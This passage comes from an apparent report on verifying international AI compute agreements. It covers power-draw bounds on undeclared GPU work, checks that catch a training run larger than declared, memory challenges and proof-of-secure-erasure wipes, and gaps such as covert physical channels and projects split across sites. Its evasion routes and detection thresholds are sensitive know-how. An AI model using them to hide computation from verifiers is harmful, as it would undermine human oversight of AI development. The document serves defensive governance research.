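The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could do in 16-bit arithmetic. This is the worst case and may not be achievable. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. When declared work fills the chip completely, the time limit is zero and nothing can be hidden, regardless of the meter reading.

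The bound falls if the verifier knows or assumes more. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The power drawn and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from a rerun at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles the language-model layers tested | 0.071 |
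| The chip had a program loaded the whole time | 0.059 |

The second row already requires a reliable way to observe the chip's clock speed from outside, which nobody can yet deploy. Without it, the rerun barely lowers the bound, which stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and don't extend their result to a whole facility. If the bound of 0.059 applied to each of 200,000 chips, undeclared work could use the equivalent of 11,800 chips, about 15 times as many as a forbidden run of 10^25 operations would need to finish in a year.

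The pattern of power use might also show what kind of work is running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp, whose classifier told training apart from inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models it had not seen before. An operator under an AI agreement may well try to hide its work, but the paper notes that studies of power signatures on high-performance computers assumed an operator who wasn't trying to hide anything.

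### Training runs larger than declared

Compute accounting subtracts the declared work from the total, so the verifier also has to know that a declared training run was no larger than the operator said. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer commits beforehand to a maximum number of operations. Each proof of a step then adds that step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still within the limit:

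F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step

F(t) ≤ F_max

This adds fewer than 100 constraints to a proof. But the number of operations per step comes from the trainer's specification, so a trainer could cheat by doing more than it specified. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues identify four ways to do this, which are wider layers, more layers, more data and more steps. Opening a single weight exposes wider layers, challenging one full step exposes extra layers, and the taps' count of communication rounds exposes extra steps. Extra layers also increase the traffic between servers.

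Only extra data takes repeated sampling. If the trainer uses α times as much data as it declared, Q openings detect the cheating with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

With ten times the data and two openings, this is 99%. The trainer could instead use the extra data in additional steps, but the taps would then count too many rounds of communication.

These four checks are cheap because each looks for one specific kind of cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that they would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a run the size of Llama 3.1's, compared with $7 million to $14 million for proving 500 to 1,000 full steps. They keep the full-step proofs as their default because a formal analysis might reveal cases that the four checks miss.

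All four compare a run with its own declaration, so they would miss a second, undeclared run on other chips. A verifier would have to detect that run from the traffic between servers, the account of chip time, or memory.

### Memory challenges and wipes

Hidden training has to store its weights somewhere, and the verifier can try to leave no space for them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a scheme in which a chip keeps a prescribed block of data in its fast memory. At random moments, the chip must run a calculation that reads from this block and return the result and the time taken. If the operator has moved the block to slower memory, the answer should come late. The chip can run other programs during the test, so the test limits the memory available for hidden work but not the computing time.

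A memory wipe erases whatever a hidden job has accumulated. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments with a method called proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends a short key, from which the machine computes enough data to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for the reply. A machine that kept something else in memory has to recompute the missing values and will reply too late.

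Recomputation is slow because each value depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n, L(p1), …, L(pk))

where p1 to pk are the locations whose values go into location n. In the experiments, a processor could compute about 40,900 hashes within the time limit of one millisecond. The engineers therefore arranged the dependencies so that recomputing a missing value takes at least 65,536.

Amodo Design estimates, from tests on Nvidia H200 chips and their host processor, that wiping a tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. Including the tray's 15 terabytes of disk storage could raise this to more than 24 hours, because the disk in the test averaged about 160 megabytes a second instead of the advertised 4,000. The engineers expect that less than a gigabyte would have to be left unwiped for the operating system and drivers. All the devices must be wiped at the same time, including network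 switches, which also contain memory. Otherwise the operator could move data from one device to another.

Wipes are most useful together with a limit on outgoing data. A full checkpoint of a model like Llama 3.1 takes up about 4 terabytes. At 40 Mbit/s, moving one checkpoint of that size out of the building would take more than nine days, so wiping all machines once a day would destroy a hidden training run's progress first. A smaller model's checkpoint would take less time to move. If each wipe took 43 minutes, daily wipes would take up 3% of the operator's computing time.

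*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for wipes every few minutes, roughly ten times faster than Amodo Design's estimate allows. The wipes are meant to erase a new version of a model before an operator can finish uploading it to the monitored servers. At the limit of 100 kilobytes a second that the author assumes for each server rack, uploading three gigabytes would take about eight hours. The wipes would also have to be very thorough, because a one-gigabyte model takes up only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each. The author found no prototype that met the target for wipes, the 95% target for accounting, or the target of reducing hidden output to less than 0.01% of the traffic. After further discussions, the author added that recomputing outputs and testing memory were probably workable at short notice.

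### Limits of the accounts

The record of outgoing traffic misses any physical signal that leaves the building without using a monitored cable. Cankaya and colleagues rely on guards and the building's isolation to deal with such signals. They think trying to stop every bit is probably futile, but that slow channels can't carry the results of most useful computations. For computations whose results are small enough to get out this way, they rely on checks of how the chips are used, and they call for more study of hidden work that could do harm with very little output.

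Incoming data are also hard to control. The gateway hashes what comes in but doesn't limit it, because customers can send any text or file. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a later version might reword requests without changing their meaning, although this could make the service worse. Frequent wipes would also help, since they erase anything that came in earlier.

No monitor can account for computers that the verifier doesn't know exist. Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make them. The count would have to be accurate, because Cankaya estimates the world's stock at 15 million H100 equivalents, and one percent of that is equivalent to 150,000 H100s. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, intelligence agencies' past counts of hidden weapons had a median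 error of 15%. The author expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but doubts that anyone could rule out that 5% of chips are hidden.

An operator could also divide a forbidden project between monitored and unmonitored sites, so that the work at each monitored site looks permissible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list training across several data centres as an open problem. Scher and Thiergart think it may be necessary to monitor even fairly small sites, such as those with 5,000 chips, and to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an external link just fast enough for text and too slow for the data that chips exchange in training. This restriction works only while training needs far more communication than inference does, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* finds no fundamental reason why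 it always should.
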